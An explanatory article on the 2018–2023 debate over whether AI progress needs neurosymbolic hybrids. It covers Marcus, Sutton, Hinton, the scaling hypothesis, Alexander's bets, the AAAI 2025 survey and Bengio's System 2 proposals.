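# Predictions that further AI progress would need neurosymbolic hybrids

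## What are neural networks, symbols and hybrids of the two?

Neurosymbolic AI is a branch of research that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbol manipulation, the rule-based handling of variables that underlies algebra and ordinary software. Between 2018 and 2023, some researchers predicted that neural networks would not get much further, or would never become reliable, unless their builders added explicit symbols, structured representations or built-in knowledge. Others expected larger networks to be enough. People still disagree about who was right, partly because they disagree about what counts as a hybrid. The debate began before today's neural networks existed, and much of its vocabulary comes from 1980s psychology and philosophy.

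### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units and the connections between them. Every connection has a weight, a number that can be positive or negative. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, so its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). Input units hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Output units hold the answer, and layers of "hidden" units sit in between. Deep learning is the training of networks with many hidden layers, which is what "deep" refers to.

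A neural network gets its weights from training, rather than from a person writing them by hand. The weights start out random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains. Training then presents the network with an example, such as a scanned digit with the label "2", and compares the network's output with the label. An algorithm called back-propagation shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the right answer. This typically goes on for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described the result as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from pixels to digits, from sounds to words or, in a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, from the pixels of an Atari screen to joystick positions. The weights of a digit-reading network turn most pictures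 of a 2 into the answer "2", including new pictures if training went well, but the network contains no definition of a "2".

The network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million adjustable parameters (mostly weights) and 650,000 units, and it learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories. Scaling means improving such a network by giving it more parameters, data and computation while leaving its design largely unchanged. Scaling became its own research programme after 2020, when Jared Kaplan and collaborators at the company OpenAI reported "scaling laws" for language networks. Marcus summarised their finding in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus: the more data the networks received, the better they performed.

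Even a network that learns everything from data starts from some assumptions. Researchers call an assumption designed into the system before it sees any data a built-in prior or inductive bias. Convolution is the standard example. In a plain network, the connections that process the top left of a picture are separate from those that process the bottom right, so the network would have to learn what a circle looks like in each place. A convolutional network uses one small set of weights at every position, so what it learns about circles in one corner applies in the others without training examples from them. Marcus quoted a complaint by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-authors that convolution handles objects that change position in the picture but not objects seen from a new angle, for which the number of feature detectors or labelled examples has to grow exponentially.

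### Symbol manipulation

Convolution builds one generalisation into a network, whereas symbol manipulation lets a programmer use as many as they can write down. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) divides symbol manipulation into four parts, all familiar from school algebra. In *y* = *x* + 2, the letters are variables, and particular numbers such as 3 or 41,706 are instances. Tying a variable to an instance, such as *x* to 3, is binding. Addition is an operation over variables, and it is defined for every number, so binding *x* to 41,706 makes *y* 41,708 even if no one has tried that number before. A network trained on many pairs such as (3, 5) and (10, 12) may come to give the same answers, but the training method does not guarantee them for numbers unlike those in the examples.

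A system can have symbols without being able to manipulate them. A symbol is just a code. In the ASCII standard, for example, the binary string 01000001 stands for the letter A. Neural networks have codes too, since a language network usually assigns each word its own list of numbers, and Marcus granted in his Nautilus essay that these lists look a good deal like symbols. But he thought most networks lacked the operations needed to manipulate symbols, which apply to any value a variable might hold.

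Programmers use the same machinery to build structured representations. A tree can record which clause of a sentence sits inside which other clause, and a database record can represent the same person through several changes of address. All web browsers and operating systems work this way, and Marcus liked to point out that the software that runs neural networks does too. The machinery has one large gap, which he conceded. Operations over variables do not explain learning, so somebody has to supply the rules.

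### What each had done by 2018

By the start of 2018, deep learning had the best results in speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation, tasks where examples are plentiful and roughly matching them helps a lot. It did worse when the test differed from the examples. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a successor of DeepMind's Atari system that had been trained on the brick-breaking game Breakout. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%. These networks were far smaller than later ones, but the first predictions were about them.

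Symbolic AI, by contrast, predictably ran search engines, route planners and the opponents in computer games. It had done poorly at recognising images and speech, where nobody could write down the rules.

Spell-checking illustrates the trade-off between the two approaches. Programmers used to write rules for the kinds of mistakes people make, such as doubling a letter or swapping two adjacent letters to type "teh" for "the". The computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out that, with enough search logs, they could instead look at how users correct themselves. The logs work better for common mistakes. But Google also corrected "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", and the logs don't help with a mistake that probably nobody had made before. Marcus concluded that one would obviously want both methods. His argument is hard to fault for spell-checkers, but people dispute whether it applies to intelligence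 in general.

### Implementing symbols or replacing them

A symbol system can be built out of a neural network, so the two need not be competing approaches. This point is central to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The paper was about the human mind, and it criticised connectionism, the movement that hoped to explain the mind with neural networks.

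Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The first is a network with one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", wired so that activity in the first excites the second. The second machine has a tape and a rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The network's labels are only notes for the human reader, and changing them would not affect how it runs. On the tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the rule responds to that structure. The same rule therefore works however complex the expressions on either side of the "and" are, while the network needs new nodes and wiring for each case.

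Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds were clearly like the second machine. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Systematicity is expected if both thoughts are built from the same parts by the same rules, but not if each thought is a separate node.

From this, Fodor and Pylyshyn drew a distinction that has structured the debate ever since. A network may *implement* symbol manipulation, as transistors implement a word processor, or it may be meant to *replace* it. They had no objection to the first kind of network, though they thought it would leave the theory of the mind unchanged. They saw "fatal limitations" in the second. They also left connectionists a more modest option, which was to use networks only for whatever parts of thought consist of statistical inference. Marcus called networks that implement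 symbol manipulation "implementational" and those meant to replace it "eliminative", and held that nearly all work up to 2020 had been eliminative, for reasons more sociological than logical.

The distinction between neural networks and symbol systems is less sharp than it looks. Chater and Oaksford objected in a 1990 reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, that connectionists had already tried many times to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. The same year, Paul Smolensky published a way to bind variables inside a network. His method represents a role such as "the one who loves" and a filler such as "John" as two lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds together the resulting grids for all the roles in the sentence. Multiplying the sum by the list for one role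 gives back its filler, provided the role lists are suitably independent. It is unclear whether this is a symbol system in a network or an alternative to a symbol system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that with such designs, the presence of symbolic processing may become a matter of degree.

### A short history to 2018

The two traditions began together. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how simple networks of idealised neurons could process propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". By the late 1950s researchers had split into separate camps. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks were severely limited, and interest in networks declined for more than a decade. Networks returned in the 1980s, when many advocates presented them as an alternative to symbols. They faded again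 in the early 2000s, then came back in 2012 and have remained prominent since.

Meanwhile, some researchers tried to reconcile the two approaches. Hinton edited a journal issue on "connectionist symbol processing" in 1990, and the best-known early hybrid, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network), dates from around the same time. According to the survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), its builders wanted hand-written and learned classifiers to make up for each other's flaws. KBANN turns rules into network weights. For the rule "A if B and C", the unit for A gets positive connections from B and C and a threshold that only the two together can reach. A "not" in the rule becomes a negative connection. The network starts training as a copy of the rules, and back-propagation then corrects them using data. In *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), d'Avila Garcez, Gori and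 colleagues credit KBANN with useful applications in bioinformatics and describe a successor, CILP, that applied the same method to networks containing loops.

These systems handled propositional logic, which has no variables. They could easily represent "If it rains, the street is wet", but had trouble with "every *x* that is a parent of *y* is older than *y*". The usual remedy was to replace the general rule with many particular statements, which tends to produce very large networks. The first hybrids therefore brought logic into networks but mostly left out variable binding, the feature that the critics of neural networks cared about most. During the 2000s, other researchers kept the variables and attached probabilities or weights to logical rules, in systems such as Markov logic networks and ProbLog. *CPUNeSy* (2026) counts these systems as a separate wave. A survey from the middle of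 that decade, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, still described usable applications as a goal for the field. Marcus, who favored hybrids, admitted that they "never got much traction". He wrote that the results were not compelling, perhaps because the neural networks of the time were too weak.

### A hybrid at work

By the late 2010s, neural networks had become good enough for a new generation of hybrids to use them for perception. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built one that answers questions about pictures, described in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*. Most of their tests used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?"

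First, a neural network finds the objects in the picture and turns each into a list of numbers. Then a separate small network for each attribute, such as colour or shape, uses that list to place the object in a space for that attribute. The concept "cube" is a point in the space of shapes, and the closer an object lies to it, the higher the probability that the object is a cube.

Second, another neural network translates the question into a program. The program can use only thirteen operations, which the researchers defined in advance. These include Filter (keep the objects that fit a concept), Relate (find the objects that stand in some relation to a given one), Count, and Query (report an attribute). The question above becomes `Query(colour, Filter(cube, Relate(right, Filter(red-matte, Scene))))`.

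Third, an executor runs the program from the inside out. This part is ordinary hand-written code and learns nothing. It passes along a list with one number per object, the probability that the object is still in play. Filter, for instance, compares each object's number with the probability that the object fits the concept and keeps the smaller of the two. With made-up figures for a scene of three objects, the run looks like this:

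| Operation | Red matte sphere | Blue cube, to its right | Green cube, to its left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter red-matte | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relate right | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Filter cube | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Query colour | | answer: blue | |

This example includes all four parts of symbol manipulation. Filter is an operation over two variables, a set of objects and a concept, and it works the same way whatever values the networks bind to them.

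Training needs only pictures, questions and answers; nobody has to label the colours or write out the programs. Because the executor works with probabilities, back-propagation can pass through it and correct the vision networks when an answer is wrong. The network that writes the programs learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the researchers did not start training with scenes of few objects, the vision networks stayed at about the level of random guessing.

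When trained on all the CLEVR pictures, the hybrid scored 99.2%, about the same as two purely neural ways of carrying out the reasoning, MAC (98.9%) and TbD (99.1%). With a tenth of the pictures, the hybrid still scored 98.9%, while MAC fell to 67.3% and TbD to 54.2%. Mao and colleagues attributed this to the executor, because they had programmed in how to reason over concepts and the system did not have to learn it. When trained only on small scenes and simple questions and then tested on larger scenes and harder questions, the hybrid scored 98.8% and TbD 91.9%. This test was slightly easier for both systems than it sounds, because the parts that translate questions had already trained on the full range.

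The hand-written parts also had drawbacks. The thirteen operations fit CLEVR because its questions come from programs of the same kind, and the system picked out the important words in each question with hand-coded rules and a known vocabulary. For ordinary photographs with questions written by people, the researchers used a conventional grammar parser to produce the programs, and the hybrid was only about as accurate as MAC and a simpler neural network.

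## What did each side predict between 2018 and 2023?

The two sides disagreed about whether AI needed hybrids like the CLEVR system, though few people would have denied that they were worth building. The claim that hybrids were necessary would be wrong as soon as a neural network reached the same goal without one. Many statements that people now remember as predictions of failure claimed only that hybrids were promising, which would be wrong only if hybrids turned out to be of little use. The predictions also concerned different goals, from trustworthy software to general intelligence, and hardly anyone set a date.

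### Marcus, 2018 to 2022

Marcus made the best-known predictions, starting in January 2018, when he wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten problems, including the need for huge amounts of data and trouble telling causes from correlations. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so individually they describe the technology of the time rather than its future. He based his prediction on networks' trouble with cases unlike their training examples, which he thought lay behind most of the ten problems. Nobody had found a general remedy for this within deep learning. He concluded that researchers would need "different kinds of solutions" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines that solve unfamiliar problems as flexibly as people do.

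In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Gary Marcus suggested four directions for research: hybrids, unsupervised learning (which doesn't need human labels), ideas from research on how people think and how children develop, and harder tests. He wrote that integrating deep learning with symbolic systems "may be" the right move, but he gave no date. He also conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning, which left open how far very large but finite amounts would go.

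His harder tests come closest to a criterion for success in the paper. One was to watch any video and answer open-ended questions about it, such as what the main character wants. Another was to get better at one shooting game by learning a different one. A third was for a robot to put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from instructions. But he did not say that a neural network without added symbols would fail these tests.

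By February 2020 Marcus had strengthened his claim and lowered the goal. In *The Next Decade in AI* he aimed for "robust" intelligence, which he considered more modest than AGI. A robust system would reliably apply what it knows to a wide range of problems, as people would expect of an ordinary adult, but it need not be superhuman. Marcus proposed four steps: build hybrid architectures, give them large stores of knowledge (some of it built in from the start), improve the methods for reasoning over that knowledge, and finally build systems that form "cognitive models", which are internal records of who and what is in a situation that the system updates as things happen.

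Marcus used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to illustrate what was missing. He told it that he had dropped off his clothes at the dry cleaners and had not picked them up yet, then asked where they were. GPT-2 answered, "at my mom's house", which is the right kind of answer, a location, but the wrong one. Google's chatbot Meena, which was trained on almost ten times as much text, named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines. Marcus thought that more data would probably not solve the problem, and compared the hope that reasoning would emerge from ever more text to "waiting for a miracle".

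This time he called hybrids "necessary for robust intelligence, but not sufficient". Without detailed internal models, he wrote, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2". He was more measured in a footnote, where he was "fairly confident" that robust intelligence would depend on some hybrid of symbolic operations and machine learning, though a better learning method might replace deep learning. He argued that symbol manipulation was the only known machinery that could handle abstract knowledge reliably. That is a good reason to try symbol manipulation, but it doesn't show that nobody will find, or train, something else that works.

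The paper also contains his only forecast with even a rough date. He predicted that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do largely without symbol manipulation. This forecast is about opinions, so it could come true because researchers changed their minds, whether or not hybrids proved necessary.

It is also unclear how much symbol manipulation a system needs to count as a hybrid. In a diagram of where robust AI must lie, Marcus required operations over variables, structured representations and records for individuals. His examples of existing hybrids met a looser standard. They included Google Search, which combines neural networks with a symbolic database of facts, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which uses networks to judge positions and a search algorithm to explore possible moves. He also counted OpenAI's robot hand for Rubik's cube,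 because a symbolic algorithm worked out the solution and a network only moved the fingers. By that standard, some of the best-known AI systems of 2020 were already hybrids.

In his March 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus objected that the scaling laws measured how well a network predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He thought there were signs of this already. According to research from DeepMind and elsewhere, models even larger than GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, were starting to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A Google paper concluded that making such models bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy. Although the essay was titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus wrote more cautiously in the text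 that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

He gave four reasons to prefer hybrids:

- Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and it would be foolish to relearn all of it from scratch.
- Deep learning still struggled even with arithmetic.
- Symbols were better suited to complex reasoning, to representing how parts form wholes and to searching databases. They also make it easier to verify a system mathematically, as chip designers do.
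- Nobody could see exactly why a neural network made the decisions it did.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Language models learn from written recipes and histories, so the point about symbolic knowledge does not obviously count against them, and the point about arithmetic might not hold for a better model. The objections about verification and opacity are more lasting, but they concern whether people can trust a system, and would apply even to a network that matched human abilities. Marcus's claim was weaker than the one he had made in 2020. He thought it "very likely" that AI would need to return to symbols, and hybrids seemed to him "the best way forward".

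His most recent evidence came from NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, so players cannot memorise the layout. At a competition in late 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. The result reflected badly on deep learning, but the winning program was not a hybrid.

That June, Marcus explained what he expected in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who quoted it in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and that it was more likely to answer a given question correctly, but he saw no reason to think that anyone had fixed the underlying problem, the lack of cognitive models. So the wall he predicted was a kind of fault that would remain however much the scores improved, not an end to all progress. His prediction is harder to test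 than one of a complete halt, because critics can keep finding mistakes in almost any system, and he did not say how rare the mistakes would have to become before he changed his mind.

### Other advocates of structure

Most other researchers who wanted more than plain neural networks either made weaker claims or thought that something other than symbols was missing. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, likened machine learning to fitting curves to data. In *The Book of Why* (2018, with Dana Mackenzie), he argued that a machine cannot learn from data alone what would happen if someone intervened in the world, and that it also needs a model of causes and effects. Pearl's models are explicit diagrams that would fit well into a hybrid, but he considered the causal model necessary rather than the hybrid itself.

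The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues emphasised that people learn complex rules from far fewer examples than networks do. In 2017 Lake and Marco Baroni tested sentence-processing networks of the time and found that they failed "spectacularly" when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, also thought networks generalised poorly beyond their training data, but he wanted to extend deep learning itself. Marcus was sympathetic to Bengio's proposals but doubted they would be enough.

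Researchers in the neurosymbolic field usually claimed that hybrids were the best next step. Artur Garcez and Luis Lamb, who had published a book on such systems in 2009, called neurosymbolic AI the "third wave" of AI in a 2020 paper and hoped it would be easier to explain and trust. The same year, Henry Kautz sorted hybrids by how their neural and symbolic parts fit together in a lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented a widely used type of neural network for sequences, wrote in 2022 that neurosymbolic AI was the most promising approach to what he called broad AI. These claims could all be true even if neural networks also succeeded without symbolic parts.

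Institutions also funded the idea. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion on its own "third wave" of AI, in which machines would reason about context as well as learn from data. Marcus wrote that by 2022 large groups at IBM, Intel, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had begun to invest seriously in neurosymbolic approaches. These companies were also investing in neural networks, so this shows little more than that they thought hybrids were worth trying.

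### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton argues that the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

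Sutton's explanation starts with the exponentially falling price of computation. During a typical research project, the available computing power barely changes, so one of the few ways to get better results is to build in what the researchers know about the problem. This always helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying. But over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that make it less able to use that power. Progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use the extra power eventually overtakes the system. Sutton granted that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but wrote that in practice they compete for researchers' time.

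He gave four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later continued the trend. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or particular shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks.

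Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering things, above all search and learning, rather than the discoveries themselves. He thought the contents of minds were endlessly complex, and advised people to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents. In the same year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis recommended almost the opposite. Their recipe for common sense began with systems that can represent time, space, causality, physical objects and people.

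Marcus replied in 2020 that all of Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks, such as Go, which has fixed rules. Open-ended tasks without fixed rules include interpreting a news story and solving a one-off problem like the one on Apollo 13, where the astronauts had to improvise an air filter before they ran out of air. This was a fair objection to Sutton's evidence, and it made open-ended language an obvious place to test who was right.

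Marcus and Sutton disagreed less about symbols than they appeared to. Search is a classic technique of symbolic AI, and Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it used tree search, so both men could cite the program as evidence. Sutton objected to knowledge that people put in by hand. His argument allows for a system that discovers its own rules and manipulates them as symbols. He also accepted that designers must build in something, since modern vision networks still use convolution. He set no date, and he did not say that the networks of 2019 would reach human intelligence just by getting larger.

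### Hinton's forecast

Hinton objected to using symbols at all. At a Stanford workshop in 2015, he compared them to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once believed light waves needed to travel through. He thought researchers had made the same kind of mistake by assuming that intelligence must use symbols because the only systems they knew with the required properties did. According to Nautilus, he later told European Union leaders that any further investment in symbolic approaches would be "a huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars.

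Hinton's most quoted forecast, that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). The headline leaves out the rest of his sentence, where he said this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". His example of a past breakthrough was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. He especially wanted new ways to carry out reasoning with large vectors (lists of numbers that describe the activity of many units). He also wanted a massive increase in scale, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the human brain has about 100 trillion connections. He did not say when any of this would happen.

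Hinton was milder about symbols in this interview than he had been in 2015. He called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try", though he guessed that symbols exist only in the outside world and that the brain works on big vectors. Although the headline doesn't show it, he and Marcus both thought that enlarging the existing designs would not be enough. They disagreed about whether the missing ideas would come from inside deep learning.

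At least one of Hinton's forecasts had a clear deadline. In 2016 he told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. The forecast has little bearing on whether AI needs symbolic methods, but it shows that deep learning's supporters, like its critics, could be overconfident.

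### The scaling hypothesis

A stronger view, that most progress would come from making models larger, gained support when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Before the 2020s, most AI researchers looked for progress in new architectures, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier network. Gwern reported in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that, "to the surprise of most (including myself)", this increase did not bring the diminishing returns many people had expected.

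The pseudonymous writer Gwern described the scaling hypothesis roughly as the claim that neural networks generalise better and show new abilities as they take in more data and computation. This is a stronger claim than the scaling laws, which do not predict at what size a model will be able to do arithmetic, or whether it ever will. It is also stronger than the view of Hinton, who thought several breakthroughs were still needed.

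### Alexander's exchange with Marcus

In June 2022 Alexander tested whether the faults Marcus had found were permanent. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he gave a newer and larger version of GPT-3 fifteen prompts from articles in which Marcus had shown GPT-2 or GPT-3 failing. GPT-2 had added one trophy to two trophies and got five, and the new model got three. The original GPT-3 had written that a person drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it and died, while the new model wrote that the person took a sip to see how it tasted. Alexander also tried similar questions with different details, to check that OpenAI had not just added the published examples by hand.

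By Alexander's count, the new model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were graded, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 had failed. It still answered that a bottle would be a third full after all the water had come out. The comparison favours the new model, because Marcus had chosen prompts on which the older models failed, so a successor could only do as well or better. Alexander stressed that the results did not prove Marcus wrong, but they do show that a particular mistake is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

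In his second post, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made a more general argument. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while the human brain has a hundred trillion by an estimate Alexander called "irresponsible". He asked why anyone would conclude that no system of this kind will ever reason well if one 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasons badly and one 1,000 times smaller reasons noticeably better.

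Alexander suspected that people's models of the world grow out of simpler pattern-matching, and that a large enough network might develop them in the same way. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had put to GPT, and she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child proves very little, but his point was that she made mistakes without missing any part of the brain that adults have. He put the chance that he was right about this at "close to 50-50".

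Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and answered the title's question "Probably so," which is fairly close to Alexander's 50-50. Others joined the argument by email. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

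### Bets and dated tests

Marcus offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. If it had basically the same architecture with more data, he and Davis would need only a day to find many failures in its reasoning about physics, time and causes. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. The bet could not have settled their disagreement, which was about whether such failures would keep disappearing in later models. Alexander published his own forecasts instead:

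| Forecast | Alexander's confidence |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems (for example, it beats a ten-year-old) | 66% |
| When most people agree that AGI has arrived, it descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
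| The same, and it involves no paradigm shift centred on deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours | 66% |
| The same, and it involves no further paradigm shift at all, beyond basics such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% |

The fourth line is the most direct numerical forecast about hybrids in this debate. Subtracting it from the third leaves 24%, which is the chance one of Marcus's main opponents gave that AGI would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning and also include a deliberate neurosymbolic addition. The forecast cannot be resolved until most people agree that AGI exists and agree on what counts as an addition.

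Alexander made one bet, with a reader called Vitor. Image generators in 2022 often muddled the details of a description, for instance by giving one character's clothes to another. Alexander expected better models to fix this soon. Vitor thought that fixing it required an internal model of the world and was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. They set a three-year limit. Alexander announced after three months that he had won, withdrew the claim when readers objected that the pictures were not quite right, and announced it again in July 2025 after trying a newer OpenAI model. The outcome counts against the idea that drawing such scenes would require human-level AI, but the bet did not address whether progress would need hybrids.

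Marcus's December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, also won't show whether AI needed symbols to progress. They chose ten difficult tasks, and Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. The result will show how capable AI has become, but a hybrid that did all ten tasks would lose Marcus the bet while supporting his theory.

### Where the camps stood in 2025 and 2026

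AAAI surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers and probably included few people who build the largest models.

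News coverage reported that 76% of respondents to AAAI's survey thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a verdict on large language models, but AAAI had asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", which is broader. The question was only about whether scaling would be enough, so the answers don't show what respondents thought should be added.

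AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The remaining 38.2% said 25% or less. This suggests strong support for hybrids among those who answered. However, only a little over 55% of the survey's respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of these said the topic was relevant to their own research. If all 260 or so answered this question, the 61.8% comes to about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample.

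It is also unclear what it would mean for half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, since nobody has a unit for measuring this. Only 23.7% of the same group thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. More of them (76.9%) rated integrating learning with reasoning as very important, which fits the weaker claim that hybrids are promising. The panel listed as an open question how far symbolic reasoning would be "necessary or sufficient" to overcome the limits of language models.

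By then some of the best-known advocates of learning had also turned against scaling language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that these models were the wrong route to intelligence because they learn to imitate what people write rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. LeCun held that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that develops "world models", networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Neither wanted people to write in the missing knowledge by hand. Someone who shared their views could have been among the 76% who doubted that scaling would be enough and still have said that human-level reasoning requires no symbolic techniques.

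## What was "System 2" deep learning, and did it call for symbols?

Like Marcus, Bengio doubted that larger networks would be enough, but he expected to find the missing parts within deep learning. From 2017 he and his colleagues at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, worked towards neural networks that would reason deliberately as well as recognise things at a glance. They borrowed several ideas from classical AI, including variables that can stand for anything, but Bengio did not want to bring back symbolic AI itself.

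### Two kinds of thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms System 1 and System 2 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, intuitive thought, such as recognising a friend's face. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thought, such as planning a route through an unfamiliar city. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, illustrate the difference with someone driving home from the office. The driver can chat with a passenger on a familiar road, but may have to ask the passenger to be quiet at an unexpected road block.

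The two kinds of thinking depend on each other. People learning a foreign language apply its grammar rules slowly and deliberately at first, and with practice the rules become habits. Deliberate thought also needs intuition to suggest what to think about, because nobody can examine every possible plan.

Bengio (2019) applied the distinction to AI in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a lecture given on 11 December 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He asked whether it was "enough to just grow datasets, model sizes, computer speed". He thought AI was still far from human level because it needed too many examples, relied on labels from people and made stupid errors. His slides assigned System 1 to "current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 to "future DL".

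Bengio's main concern was out-of-distribution generalisation, which means getting cases right that differ systematically from the training examples. A person trapped in a car can work out that a headrest might break the window, even if they have never seen or heard of anyone using one that way. The usual theory of machine learning guarantees nothing about such cases, because it assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bengio concluded that researchers needed a different assumption about how new situations relate to old ones, and should build it into the network as a prior.

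### Attention and names

The starting point was attention, a method that Bengio had helped to introduce in 2014 for machine translation. To choose the next French word, a translation network usually needs only a few words of the English sentence, and attention lets it learn which ones. Each stored element has two lists of numbers, a key that describes what the element is and a value that holds its content. The part of the network that needs information produces a third list, the query, and the network compares this with every key. In matrix form, the calculation is:

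Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a network has stored a ball's position, the ball's colour and a table's position, and another part of the network needs the ball's position. If the three scores are 4, 1 and 1, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The output is mostly the ball's position, with a little of the other two values mixed in. This mixing makes the attention "soft" and the calculation smooth, so back-propagation can train the network to give the most weight to the right value.

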